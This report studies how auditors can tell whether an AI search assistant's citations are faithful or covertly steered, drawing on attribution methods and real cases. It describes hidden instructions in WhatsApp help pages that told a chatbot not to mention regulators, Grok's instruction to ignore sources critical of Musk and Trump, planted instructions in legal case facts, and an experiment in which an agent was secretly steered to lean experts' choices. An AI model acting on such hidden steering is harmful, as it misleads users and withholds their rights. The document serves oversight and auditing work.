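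### Why one version scored 79% to 90%

One version of the experiment produced far higher raw rates. The researchers planted the words in a passage that the original answer had cited for a different sentence, then checked whether the new answer cited that passage anywhere. For the baseline, the new answer cited the passage in 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The control rate was 100% because the researchers had chosen passages that the original answer cited. With nothing planted, the model repeated its answer and cited them again. On Natural Questions, the model cited the passage in 69 of 69 cases without the planted words and in 58 of 69 with them, an attributable rate of −15.9 points. The attributable rate was also negative on the other datasets. The raw rate reflected how the researchers had selected the passages and provided no evidence about post-rationalization.

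Counting only the citation for the sentence that supplied the planted words, the attributable rate in the same answers was between 10.6% and 19.7%, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. The 55% in the 2024 experiment comes from the same kind of placement. Wallat and colleagues intended to count citations for the planted phrase only, so their figure may not have this flaw, but that is hard to confirm without a control.

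The 2024 experiment found a rate of 57% for relevant but uncited passages, while the baseline's highest rate was 14.8%. A missing control probably does not explain the difference, because the control rate for that placement should be close to zero. The citation format is a more likely reason. Command R+ could attach several sources to one phrase, so it could cite the altered passage and keep the original source, whereas Khan and Bhuyan's models had to drop the original source to cite the altered passage. The experiments also used different models, and Khan and Bhuyan scored every answer, while the 2024 experiment concentrated on answers in which the planted words reappeared.

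### What it means to follow the planted words

These rates do not measure the share of a model's ordinary citations that are unfaithful. In the Joker example, the model may have taken the answer from the passage about Ledger both times and chosen the citation separately, by matching words. A citation that stays in place may also be a post-rationalization, since a model that could name the Joker actor without the passages could cite the one about Ledger only because it fits best.

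Khan and Bhuyan also raise the possibility that models citing the altered passage may have been following instructions. Their prompt told the models to answer using only the passages, and after the planting, the altered passage did contain words from the answer. The researchers have not checked any cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits.

Some evidence from inside a model supports the word-matching explanation. If a citation depended on using the document, the model's internal representation of the answer should strongly influence whether it adds a citation mark. Van Dort and Heuss found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this representation was not among the most decisive influences. They studied one small model, mostly with one document at a time, and did not trace how the model produced its answers.

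### Removing sources to measure their influence

A more direct way to test the third condition is to remove a document and see whether the claim survives. *The Deterministic Horizon* expresses the influence of document *d* on claim *c* as

influence = P(c | d present) − P(c | d removed)

Suppose an assistant has a 90% chance of mentioning company B's award when the award page is in its input. If the chance falls to 20% without the page, the page's influence is 70 percentage points. If it stays at 90%, the assistant did not need the page. *CiteShade* (2026) checks finished answers this way. It re-runs the model without each source in turn and flags an answer if the most influential source is not the one the answer cites.

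Removing sources one at a time becomes expensive when there are many of them. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method that removes many at once:

1. Split the input documents into small sources, usually sentences.
2. Keep or drop each source at random, with a 50% chance of each, and calculate the probability *p* that the model would still write the original statement. Repeat this with new random selections, typically 32 times.
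3. Convert each probability to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), a scale with no upper or lower limit.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this value from which sources were present, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.
5. Use each source's weight as its influence score.

The penalty works because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one of the paper's examples, 32 runs were enough for an input of 98 sentences.

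ContextCite looks for the sources that caused a statement, which may not be the ones that support it. If a model misreads a news report and writes something false, no source will support the claim, but ContextCite can still identify the sentence that the model misread. It can also find some kinds of steering. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on documents that contained planted instructions, and it ranked the instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

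That result depended on removing the instruction. Someone outside a company cannot delete the hidden instruction from its chat product, and a model steered through fine-tuning has no such instruction to delete. ContextCite also needs the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words, which a chat window does not normally show. With 32 extra runs, it takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the original answer.

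Later methods need less computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of removing one source at a time, partly by using a smaller model as a stand-in, which makes it faster but less accurate. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) predicts influence from attention weights, numbers inside a model that determine how much it draws on each earlier word. The paper's method, AT2, first learns from 2,000 examples which weights best predict the effect of removing text. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run. In the paper's tests, AT2 was about as accurate as methods that remove text for every answer. It requires access to the model's internals, so a developer could use it more easily than an outside auditor.

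Another approach uses Shapley values from game theory to average a document's contribution over every order in which the documents could be added. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that this is feasible only for a small number of documents. Its calculation also assumes that the documents are independent, which the paper calls unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

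### When removing a source changes nothing

Overlapping sources cause trouble for all these methods, because removing a source tests whether the model needed it, and a model can use a source it did not need. Suppose two pages report company B's award. The assistant has a 90% chance of mentioning the award if it has at least one of the pages and a 10% chance if it has neither. Removing one page at a time changes nothing, so both pages appear to have no influence. ContextCite would give each page roughly half of the full effect, because each matters only in the runs where the other is missing.

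*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in long documents with charts and tables. On one benchmark, about a fifth of the questions relied on a fact that also appeared outside the location the benchmark listed for it. The researchers gave four models inputs with such copies and hid parts of the text or page. When they hid only the listed location, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct. When they hid every copy they had identified, 20% to 53% did. So for 41% to 56% of the correct answers, hiding only the listed location failed to reveal that the answer depended on the fact. These results rest on only 25 to 32 correct answers per model, but the effect appeared in all four.

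Hiding every copy of a fact shows whether an answer depends on that fact, but not which copy the model read. If dozens of websites repeat company B's press release, a removal test may not show which one the assistant relied on.

Parametric memory also makes the effect of removing a source hard to interpret. ContextCite may give a low score to a page that states a fact the model learned in training. The low score is consistent with the third condition, but the model may also have used the page. The method can also miss indirect dependence. If an answer gives a man's birth year as 1990 and then his age as 34, the age follows from the birth year, so ContextCite may find no source for the age.

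Some researchers alter a source instead of removing it. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) gave seven open models legal cases and changed the legal authority in the question but not the facts. For example, they replaced the European Convention's article on private life with its article on torture. The models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their answers, but on human-rights and US Supreme Court cases, the verdict changed with the authority only 30% to 77% of the time.

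An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the same facts can violate both articles or neither. On another task, the verdict changed at most 22% of the time, but the researchers had replaced only the name of a precedent, and the surrounding text may have been enough to find the answer. They also hid an instruction in the facts of some human-rights cases, telling the model to find a violation. Five models' verdicts matched this instruction in 73% to 96% of cases, including some in which the model would have found a violation anyway. So a model can name the right law while other text in its input determines the verdict.

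Asking the model is simpler, but it is unclear how far to trust the reply. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had four models answer simple factual questions and then report whether each answer came from the document or from their own knowledge. Replacing the document after the model had answered never changed the report. Copying in the model's stored intermediate results from a run with the same question and answer but a different kind of document changed it every time. The reports therefore depend on a trace of how the model processed the question, and are more than a fresh guess based on the document.

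The study does not show that such reports are accurate, partly because the researchers kept only runs in which the model first gave the expected report. In the two smaller models, they could reverse at least 98.9% of the reports by adjusting the stored results, without changing the answers. An operator with access to a model's internals might be able to do the same.

### Steered claims with good citations

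A model may have been steered even if every citation in its answer is faithful. An assistant steered to mention company B's awards but not its recalls can cite every award correctly, and those citations can be faithful if the model took the details from the cited pages. The choice of facts slants the answer, but the definition of faithfulness covers only individual statements. The same applies to a model that relies entirely on search results that an operator has filtered.

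An unfaithful citation also doesn't show that someone has steered a model. On the three Wikipedia datasets, four planted words moved 9% to 15% of the baseline's citations, though nobody had steered it toward any of those passages. If a similar share of an assistant's citations about company B failed such a test, an auditor would need to know the rate for company A, and preferably also for an unsteered model.

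If an auditor can control which documents the assistant receives, removing sources can help narrow down the cause. Suppose the auditor removes every page that supports the assistant's claims about either company. If the criticism of company A disappears but the praise of company B remains, the praise does not depend on those pages. It could come from a hidden instruction or fine-tuning, or from ordinary training data in which company B has a good reputation.

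## How uneven are citations when nobody is steering them?

An unsteered assistant does not spread its citations evenly. Before treating a difference in citations between company A and company B as evidence of steering, an auditor needs to know how large a difference ordinary causes would produce. Most of the figures below come from commercial products, so outsiders cannot be certain they were free of steering. But citations also vary between repeated questions about bird feeders and between answers on mathematics and medicine, where it is hard to see who would gain from steering.

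### The same question, asked again

Repeated queries can produce different citations because the model chooses its words partly at random and the search behind it can return different documents. Sielinski, who works for the company IQRush, measured this variation by sending 200 queries on each of three topics (bird feeders, running gear and multivitamins) to Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Gemini. He repeated the queries daily for nine days and also at ten-minute intervals, which left little time for the web to change.

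One of his measures is a website's citation share:

citation share = citations to the site / all citations in the sample

In one SearchGPT sample on running gear, Tom's Guide had a citation share of about 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World about 6.0% (4.0% to 8.0%). The intervals overlap, which is only a crude test, but the difference isn't significant at the 5% level in a direct comparison either. It is 3.5 points, and the widths of the intervals imply a standard error of about 2 points. Across the platforms and topics, Sielinski found that intervals usually overlapped when two sites' shares differed by less than 5 to 7 points.

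He also checked whether the cited pages had changed between samples. Most had not, so the variation came mainly from the search systems. SearchGPT's citation pattern shifted within a batch of 200 queries, probably because similar queries were close together in the list. An auditor who asks every question about company A before starting on company B could have the same problem. Shuffling the questions would help avoid it.

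These figures concern which sites a system cites, but chance also affects whether a claim gets a link. Suppose an assistant links 80% of its claims, whichever company they are about. If an answer makes two claims about company B and each link is independent, both claims will lack a link 4% of the time. Someone who asks 25 such questions should expect to get one such answer on average.

### Links that lead nowhere

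Rao and colleagues looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, to distinguish pages that had vanished from addresses that were invented. They called a link stale if the archive had a copy and hallucinated if it did not. The archive is incomplete, so some of the links they called hallucinated may once have led to real pages.

Among ten products from 2025, the rate of apparently invented links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. OpenAI Deep Research had a fairly high rate of dead links, 10.1%, but about two-thirds of them had once worked. For four other OpenAI models, the archive had no copy of any dead link. Rao and colleagues suspect that those models wrote some addresses without retrieving the pages.

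The share of dead links also varied by subject. On a set of expert questions from 32 fields, it was 5.4% in business and 11.4% in theology, averaged over three models. The differences within one model could be larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in health and medicine.

| Model | Links per question | Dead links, all fields | Dead links, health and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
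| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.3 | 9.4% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.4 | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.7 | 4.2% | 5.3% |

Rao and colleagues describe health as consistently problematic, but GPT-5.1 did slightly better there than overall. A field that is hard for one model may therefore be no harder than average for another. If an auditor compared Claude's citations for a drug company with its citations for a maker of mathematical software, the drug company could easily look worse just because of the difference in field.

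A developer can remove most of these failures. When Rao and colleagues gave the three models a link-checking tool and let them correct their answers, the share of dead links fell below 1% for each model. GPT-5.1's share fell from 16.0% to 0.6% on the questions used for this test. Two products built on the same model could therefore have very different rates of dead links if only one checks its links.

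### Topics with few usable sources

Some websites, including Reddit and those of academic publishers, block automated visitors, which distorts an audit if those sites are cited more for one topic than another. About 18% of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit, compared with less than 1% for the other two models. Rao and colleagues checked a sample of the Reddit links by hand, found that they worked, and counted all of them as live. Counting them as dead would have raised GPT-5.1's failure rate from 8.5% to 26.7%. If people discuss company B's batteries mostly on Reddit and company A's mostly in newspapers, an audit that counts blocked links as dead could find a large gap where none exists.

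Access blocks and paywalls can also stop the assistant from reading a source. It may then leave the claim without a citation, or cite a weaker page that it can open.

On other topics, the evidence is harder to find. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. PolitiFact's scale has six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and the models could also answer "Not enough information". In one condition, the researchers also searched a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the closest matches.

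Most models used the "Not enough information" label for fewer than 10% of claims, but the rate nearly doubled for claims rated "Pants on Fire". The search was also less likely to find the matching article for those claims, and the researchers think the models may have been responding to the failed search. If so, a politician who makes more of those claims than a rival would also get more "Not enough information" labels, and the difference would look partisan to anyone who saw only the models' answers.

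### Product settings

The same study contains a striking difference between two companies' products. DeVerna and colleagues counted how many fact-checks from search-enabled models included at least one web address:

| Model | Claim only | With PolitiFact summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Search | 64% | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini Search | 63% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with search | 0.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking with search | 0% | 0% |

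The Gemini figure of 0.2% is 14 of 6,137 answers. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the Gemini models struggled to use search, and the scores for matching PolitiFact's labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, give this some support. Search raised GPT-4o's score from 0.26 to 0.76, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell from 0.32 to 0.27.

However, the Gemini models received different instructions. OpenAI's software could force answers into a fixed format, but Google's could not with search switched on, so the researchers told the Gemini models to reply in JSON with "exactly two keys", one for the label and one for the justification. That left no separate place for a source. Counting only the web addresses in the text would also miss any links that Google supplied as annotations. The near-zero rates may therefore reflect the test's set-up as much as Gemini's behaviour.

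Adding the summaries raised the larger OpenAI model's rate by 8 points and lowered the smaller one's by about 4, though both had received the same kind of instructions. Even a change meant to improve accuracy can alter how often a model cites, and the direction is hard to predict.

### Guessing

Models also differ in whether they guess or decline to answer when they don't know something. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guessed, out of those it did not answer correctly.

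A tendency to guess can produce a selective gap when a model knows more about one company than another. Suppose one model has a hallucination rate of 60% and another a rate of 5%. Users ask each model 100 factual questions about company A, which is famous, and 100 about company B, which is obscure. Both models know 95 of the answers about A and 60 of those about B. If each model guesses at the same rate about both companies, the number of guesses would be:

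| Hallucination rate | Guesses about company A | Guesses about company B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 24 |
| 5% | 0 | 2 |

Most of these guesses probably have no source to back them, so the first model would make many more unsupported claims about company B than about company A, while the second model would make few about either. Anyone who compared the two models might suspect that someone had tampered with the first. AA-Omniscience does not measure citations, and a model can attach a link to a guess, so there could be fewer uncited claims than guesses.

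### Which outlets do AI search systems cite?

An assistant can cite a source for every claim and still rely heavily on a few publishers. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025), the largest of the studies here, examines 366,087 citations from 12 models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The citations were collected between March and May 2025 from AI Search Arena, a website where people put a question to two AI search models and pick the better answer. Because real users wrote the questions, the data are closer to ordinary use than those of most audits.

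About 9% of the citations went to news outlets, and a few outlets received a disproportionate share of these. OpenAI's models cited Reuters most often, Google's cited India Times and Perplexity's cited the BBC. Yang scored how similar two models' choices of news outlet were. Pairs from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and pairs from different companies between 0.11 and 0.58. Assistants from different companies therefore normally differ this much, even when nobody has asked about a sensitive subject.

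Yang measured outlets' political leaning with a dataset that matches more than 1.5 million Twitter users to their voter registrations. An outlet scores −1 if only Democrats share its articles and +1 if only Republicans do. Yang labelled outlets below −0.33 left-leaning and those above 0.33 right-leaning. By this measure, all three companies' models favoured left-leaning outlets, though they rarely cited outlets rated low in quality.

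DeVerna and colleagues found a similar tilt in GPT-4o's search models, using the same scores. The models cited PolitiFact most, which is unsurprising because every claim in the test came from there, but the tilt remained when the researchers excluded it. PolitiFact's score is about −0.3, which is in the centre by Yang's cut-off. The scores describe an outlet's audience, and an outlet can have a mostly Democratic audience without printing slanted news.

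The tilt could come from the model, from the search engine behind it, or from what is available on the web. Several findings point to the search engine. Yang notes that audits of Google's ordinary search results have also found a left-leaning tendency. An earlier audit that Yang describes sent more than 80,000 queries to Google News and to a search tool built on GPT-4o, and the AI tool leaned left slightly less than Google News. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint test with the ratings company NewsGuard, found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at rates largely similar to those in ordinary search results.

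Users' preferences are a less likely explanation. In 1,534 head-to-head comparisons, Yang found no significant link between the political leaning of the cited outlets and which answer people preferred. Training a model to please users like these would do little to make its citations lean either way.

### Preferences for a source's name

Models also respond to the name on a source, so search only partly explains the unevenness. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, most of them fairly small, from six providers. Each model was given two news stories with the same meaning, labelled with different outlets, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. The test covered many pairs of outlets and controlled for the order of the stories. A model that judged only the text would pick each outlet about half the time.

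Several models strongly and consistently favoured particular sources. These preferences were stronger for news outlets than for academic journals or online shops, and generally stronger in the larger models. Some were sensible; for example, models picked a paper labelled as from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision.

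Other preferences were harder to justify. GPT-4.1 Nano picked Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when the label gave its name and 53% when the label gave its handle on X, @apfactcheck. Some models treated an outlet differently depending on whether its age was given in years or as a founding date. A company could lose citations this way if its best coverage, however good, appears under an unfamiliar name.

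The researchers then tested the models on real articles from AllSides, a website that presents left, centre and right coverage of the same events. The models' choices depended largely on the outlet rather than the content, and controlling for this substantially changed the conclusions about their political bias. A model that often picks left-leaning articles may be responding to the outlets' reputations and very little to the politics of the text.

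These experiments measured which item a model selects when asked to choose. Its preferences may be weaker or stronger when it cites sources while writing an answer. Khan and colleagues found that models' stated preferences often did not match the ones they showed when choosing between labelled articles, so an auditor should test a model in conditions close to its actual use.

### Partisan sites in the 2026 election

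Before the November 2026 US midterms, NewsGuard tested how seven chatbots handled partisan websites that look like local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports the results, which NewsGuard's analysts published through *Politico* in September. The prompts involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

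| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

These percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, which is a small sample. Claude's 50% would then be 12 answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 69% if the answers were independent. The order of the chatbots in the middle of the table therefore means little. The overall rate of 48.2% also does not estimate how often voters encounter these sites, because NewsGuard designed its prompts around them.

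Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%, a ratio of about three to one. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, and a system that cited articles without regard to politics would cite the busier side more. To tell whether the gap came from publishing volume or from chatbots favouring Democrats, an auditor would need to know how many relevant articles each side had published and how many of them each chatbot's search had returned.

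NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells ratings of news sites, including through a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays them inside ChatGPT and Gemini. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the audit, though the counts are simple to check.

A month later, NPR reported on a similar case. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) described sites of unknown origin that targeted key races for the House of Representatives. ChatGPT cited the sites in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Whoever runs the sites presumably wants to influence voters, but ChatGPT could cite them without anyone at OpenAI sharing that aim. Two assistants can also differ sharply on a political topic because one company filters its search results better than the other.

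### A preference that nobody chose

The learned preferences that Khan and colleagues found make steering harder to detect. They come from training, push a model's choices in a consistent direction, and are invisible to users. A preference that a developer planted on purpose would have the same three properties. But steering means a deliberate intervention, and a model can learn to favor a newspaper just from training on a lot of text that treats it as an authority.

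Comparing the suspect model with others only partly solves the problem. Khan and colleagues found that models with strong preferences tended to rank outlets in similar ways, perhaps because their training data overlap. If every company's model favours the same newspaper, one company is unlikely to have planted the preference. But a preference found in only one model can also be accidental. The researchers compared two models built from the same base, Llama 3.1 8B. Meta had trained one to follow instructions, and DeepSeek had trained the other on reasoning written by its R1 model. The two had markedly different preferences among sources, though there is no sign that either company tried to teach its model opinions about newspapers.

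Testing whether a preference survives an instruction to drop it doesn't help much either. Khan and colleagues told models to disregard their preferences among sources, with little success. A persistent preference could be deliberate, but ordinary training can produce one too.

Some cases fall in between. Suppose a developer rewards a model for citing outlets with high reliability ratings, and those outlets happen to have mostly Democratic audiences. The developer has deliberately steered the model toward reliability, and the political tilt is a side effect. If the developer then measures the tilt and keeps the reward anyway, some people would call that a political choice, while others would say the accuracy was worth the tilt. Counting citations cannot settle that disagreement, because the counts would be the same whether or not the developer knew about the tilt.

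### Checks for the ordinary causes

Several of these causes can affect the same answer, and each calls for a different check.

| Ordinary cause | Pattern it produces | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation between runs | The gap shrinks, disappears or reverses when someone repeats the question | Repeat each question many times, with the two companies' questions shuffled together |
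| Dead links | More failures in certain fields and among older pages | Look up each address in a web archive, and compare companies in the same field |
| Invented links | Failures on every topic, at a rate that depends on the product | Measure the same product's rate on unrelated topics |
| Sites that block automated visitors | Topics that rely on journals or forums look badly sourced | Open a sample of the failed links in an ordinary browser |
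| Scarce or paywalled sources | More bare claims and non-answers about obscure subjects | Give the model equally good documents on both subjects |
| Format and search settings | Links are rare in all of a product's answers, or in all answers of one format | Rerun the questions with default settings, and look for links stored outside the text |
| Recall of older facts, search for newer ones | Recent events have links and long-standing facts do not | Ask about facts of the same age for both companies, or require a search every time |
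| Guessing | Unsupported claims cluster on subjects the model knows poorly | Ask factual questions with known answers about both companies, and count wrong answers and refusals |
| Skewed search results | The cited outlets resemble those in ordinary search results | Compare the citations with the pages that the search returned |
| One side publishes more | Citations rise with the number of articles | Divide each side's citations by the number of relevant articles it published |
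| Learned preference for a source's name | The model's choice changes with the label on the source | Swap the labels on identical texts |

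## What did known hidden instructions do to a chatbot's sources?

In a few cases, the text of a hidden instruction has become public, so readers can see what the operator wanted without inferring it from uneven citations. They can also work out which citation gaps the instruction should have caused and look at how people discovered it. WhatsApp's instructions for its support chatbot became public in October 2026, and those that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had given its chatbot Grok became public in February 2025. Both sets would mainly have made a chatbot leave things out, and nobody discovered either by counting citations.

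### Hidden notes on WhatsApp's help pages

On October 8, 2026, Redact, a company that sells software for deleting personal data, noticed text on a WhatsApp help page that never appeared on screen. Its staff then read all 545 pages that WhatsApp's help centre links to. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) reports that 80 of the pages contained hidden text meant for an AI, in 102 blocks. *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the text sat near an element in the page code named "HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude". Saltman runs Redact, which gains from publicity about deleting accounts, but the Internet Archive has copies of the account-deletion page with and without its hidden text.

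Most of the blocks were routine. They clarified terms that people confuse, directed questions to the right page or described paid plans. One protected users by forbidding the chatbot from suggesting that they enter a false age.

Two blocks were harder to defend. The first was for people who wanted to delete their account but had lost their phone or number. WhatsApp allows deletion only from inside the app, on the user's main phone, with the number still working. According to a visible note on the page, deactivated accounts disappear after 30 days and inactive ones generally after 120 days, or 365 in the United States. The hidden block repeated these periods and instructed the chatbot not to suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account manually or recommend using a different phone with an active number. It also included this instruction: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority,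 regulator, or supervisory authority."

The second block, on the page about reporting and blocking, applied once a user mentioned legal action, a lawyer or a court. From then on, it barred the chatbot from citing or referring to WhatsApp's terms of service, its privacy policy or any other legal document. The ban also covered privacy laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, "including when a user raises them directly". Users with legal questions were to consult a qualified professional.

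WhatsApp publishes some of this withheld information itself. Under its privacy policy for Europe, users can complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or another regulator, and always have the right to ask WhatsApp to erase their information.

WhatsApp told WIRED that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and had appeared on the public pages because of a bug, which it has fixed. A spokesperson added that the company wants its support chatbots "not to offer legal advice". This reasonably explains much of the second block, since a chatbot that misreads a contract or a statute could do real harm. It is less convincing for the first, because mentioning a regulator that the privacy policy already names is hardly legal advice.

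Nobody has shown that the chatbot obeyed the instructions. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) points out that Redact read the instructions, not the chatbot's answers. All 102 blocks were gone from the pages by October 18, but WhatsApp said the bug was why they appeared on the public pages, so their removal doesn't show that the chatbot stopped receiving them. Unlike the battery example, where a reader has a suspicious answer but no instruction, this case has public instructions but no public example of an affected answer.

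If the chatbot did obey, the likely gap is an omission of relevant evidence. Suppose a European user who has lost their phone asks what they can do, and a good answer would make three points: the account will disappear after a waiting period, the user can request erasure, and the user can complain to a regulator. Citation recall and coverage would then depend on how far the chatbot followed both blocks:

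| Invented answer | Claims | Fully supported | Citation recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes all three points, each with a link | 3 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Makes all three points, but does not cite the privacy policy | 3 | 1 | 33% | 100% |
| Mentions only the waiting period, with a link | 1 | 1 | 100% | 33% |

Recall falls only when the chatbot partly obeys, stating the user's rights but withholding the source. A chatbot that obeys completely, omitting the rights too, has the same perfect recall as one without such instructions. Its coverage does fall, provided the auditor's list comes from the privacy policy or the law. A list based on the visible note about lost phones would contain only the waiting periods.

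The second block also had a trigger, so an auditor could have tested for it by asking the chatbot about privacy rights many times and mentioning a lawyer in half of the questions. If the chatbot had left out the GDPR only when a lawyer was mentioned, that would have been good evidence of an instruction, though ordinary training might also make a chatbot more cautious around lawyers.

### Grok and the sources about Musk and Trump

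Grok is available on X, Elon Musk's social network. In February 2025, days after the release of Grok 3, users found that Grok had an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), this was in the instructions for Grok's search.

Accounts of the discovery differ. MacRumors' *Grok AI Caught Hiding 'Misinformation' References to Musk and Trump* (2025) credits users who had turned on the "Think" setting, which displays the model's reasoning. When they asked who spread the most misinformation on X, the reasoning included the text of the instruction. eWeek describes a user who asked Grok to "print out all instructions" it followed when choosing sources for that question. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*, notes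 that xAI let users read Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. Several people may have found the instruction in different ways, but in each account somebody saw its text.

Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI and its head of engineering, confirmed that the order was real. He said that an employee had added it without asking anyone at the company, because they thought it would help. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. These details come from his posts on X and can't be checked against the published instruction.

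Some evidence suggests that Grok followed the instruction. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025) reports that its journalists reproduced the behaviour once, and that by Sunday morning Grok was naming Trump again. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference, because the model's displayed reasoning referred to the instruction. Without that reasoning, two different answers would be weak evidence, since a chatbot's answers vary from run to run.

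Although the order was about sources, a citation count would probably not reveal its effect. The answer would most likely name some other spreader of misinformation and cite good sources for the choice, so citation recall would be unaffected. The answer would omit relevant evidence, and a reader could discover this only by comparing it with published reports about Musk and Trump or with the pages that Grok's search had returned.

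Grok could also have named Musk anyway, from parametric memory. Because the instruction barred it from using the supporting sources, the accusation would have had no citation, and citation recall would have fallen. The unsourced claims would then be the ones the instruction was meant to suppress, whereas in the battery example they are the ones the operator wants people to believe. A reader who saw sourced criticism of other people beside unsourced criticism of Musk might conclude that someone had steered Grok against him. The claims that lack citations are therefore an unreliable guide to who benefits from the hidden instruction.

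A later change to Grok would have been even harder to find by comparing its answers about different people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that xAI changed Grok's instructions in July 2025 to have it assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. This instruction named no one. If it reduced citations of news outlets equally for all politicians, comparing two of them would show no selective gap, and an auditor would need answers from before the change to detect the effect.

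### The inserted topic of May 2025

In the next incident, Grok added content instead of leaving it out. For several hours on May 14, 2025, many X users who asked it about unrelated matters got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* relays examples from WIRED in which users asked about the renaming of the streaming service HBO Max, proposed Medicaid cuts and the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary.

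xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok account on X at about 3:15 that morning. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not say who was responsible. It promised to publish its system prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to set up a team that would monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

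Users noticed this instruction because its effects were absurd. The affected replies could still name sources, and at least one attributed reports of high murder rates to AfriForum, a South African campaign group. Whether citation recall registered the change would depend on whether citations supported the added claims. Suppose a reply makes one supported claim about Scherzer's salary and four claims about South Africa. Recall is 20% if the four have no citations, but 100% if each links to an AfriForum page that contains the claim, even though the four claims have nothing to do with the question.

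Grok also replied to the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci with what it presented as the altered text of its prompt. Platformer warns against trusting that text, since chatbots make things up. The same doubt applied to the instructions that Grok printed in February, until Babuschkin confirmed the wording. Two computer scientists who spoke to the news site 404 Media suspected the system prompt for a different reason: editing it is the quickest way to change a chatbot's output if you don't care about side effects.

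### An experiment with a hidden lean

Nobody knows exactly how the conversations in these incidents would have gone without the instruction. An experiment can supply that comparison by assigning instructions at random. *Who's Aligned to Whom*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, did this with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect an action has. Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work, published the results in October 2026.

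In the study described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), each participant carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. They had to estimate the benefits of an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the choices they faced, each between two defensible options. They had to decide whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs, which method of comparison to use, which farms to include, and whether large producers should count for more than small ones.

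In Cornelißen's (2026) *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision, and a hidden system prompt gave the agent the result. The agent also had instructions to stay honest, not falsify data, and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option that the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The study's main measure is the difference that the lean makes to the choice of one option, here called A:

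effect = P(chooses A | agent favours A) − P(chooses A | agent favours B)

If people follow the agent 86% of the time whichever side it takes, the effect is 72 percentage points (86% − 14%), which is what the researchers found. When the agent disagreed with participants who had already taken a side, 60% of them switched.

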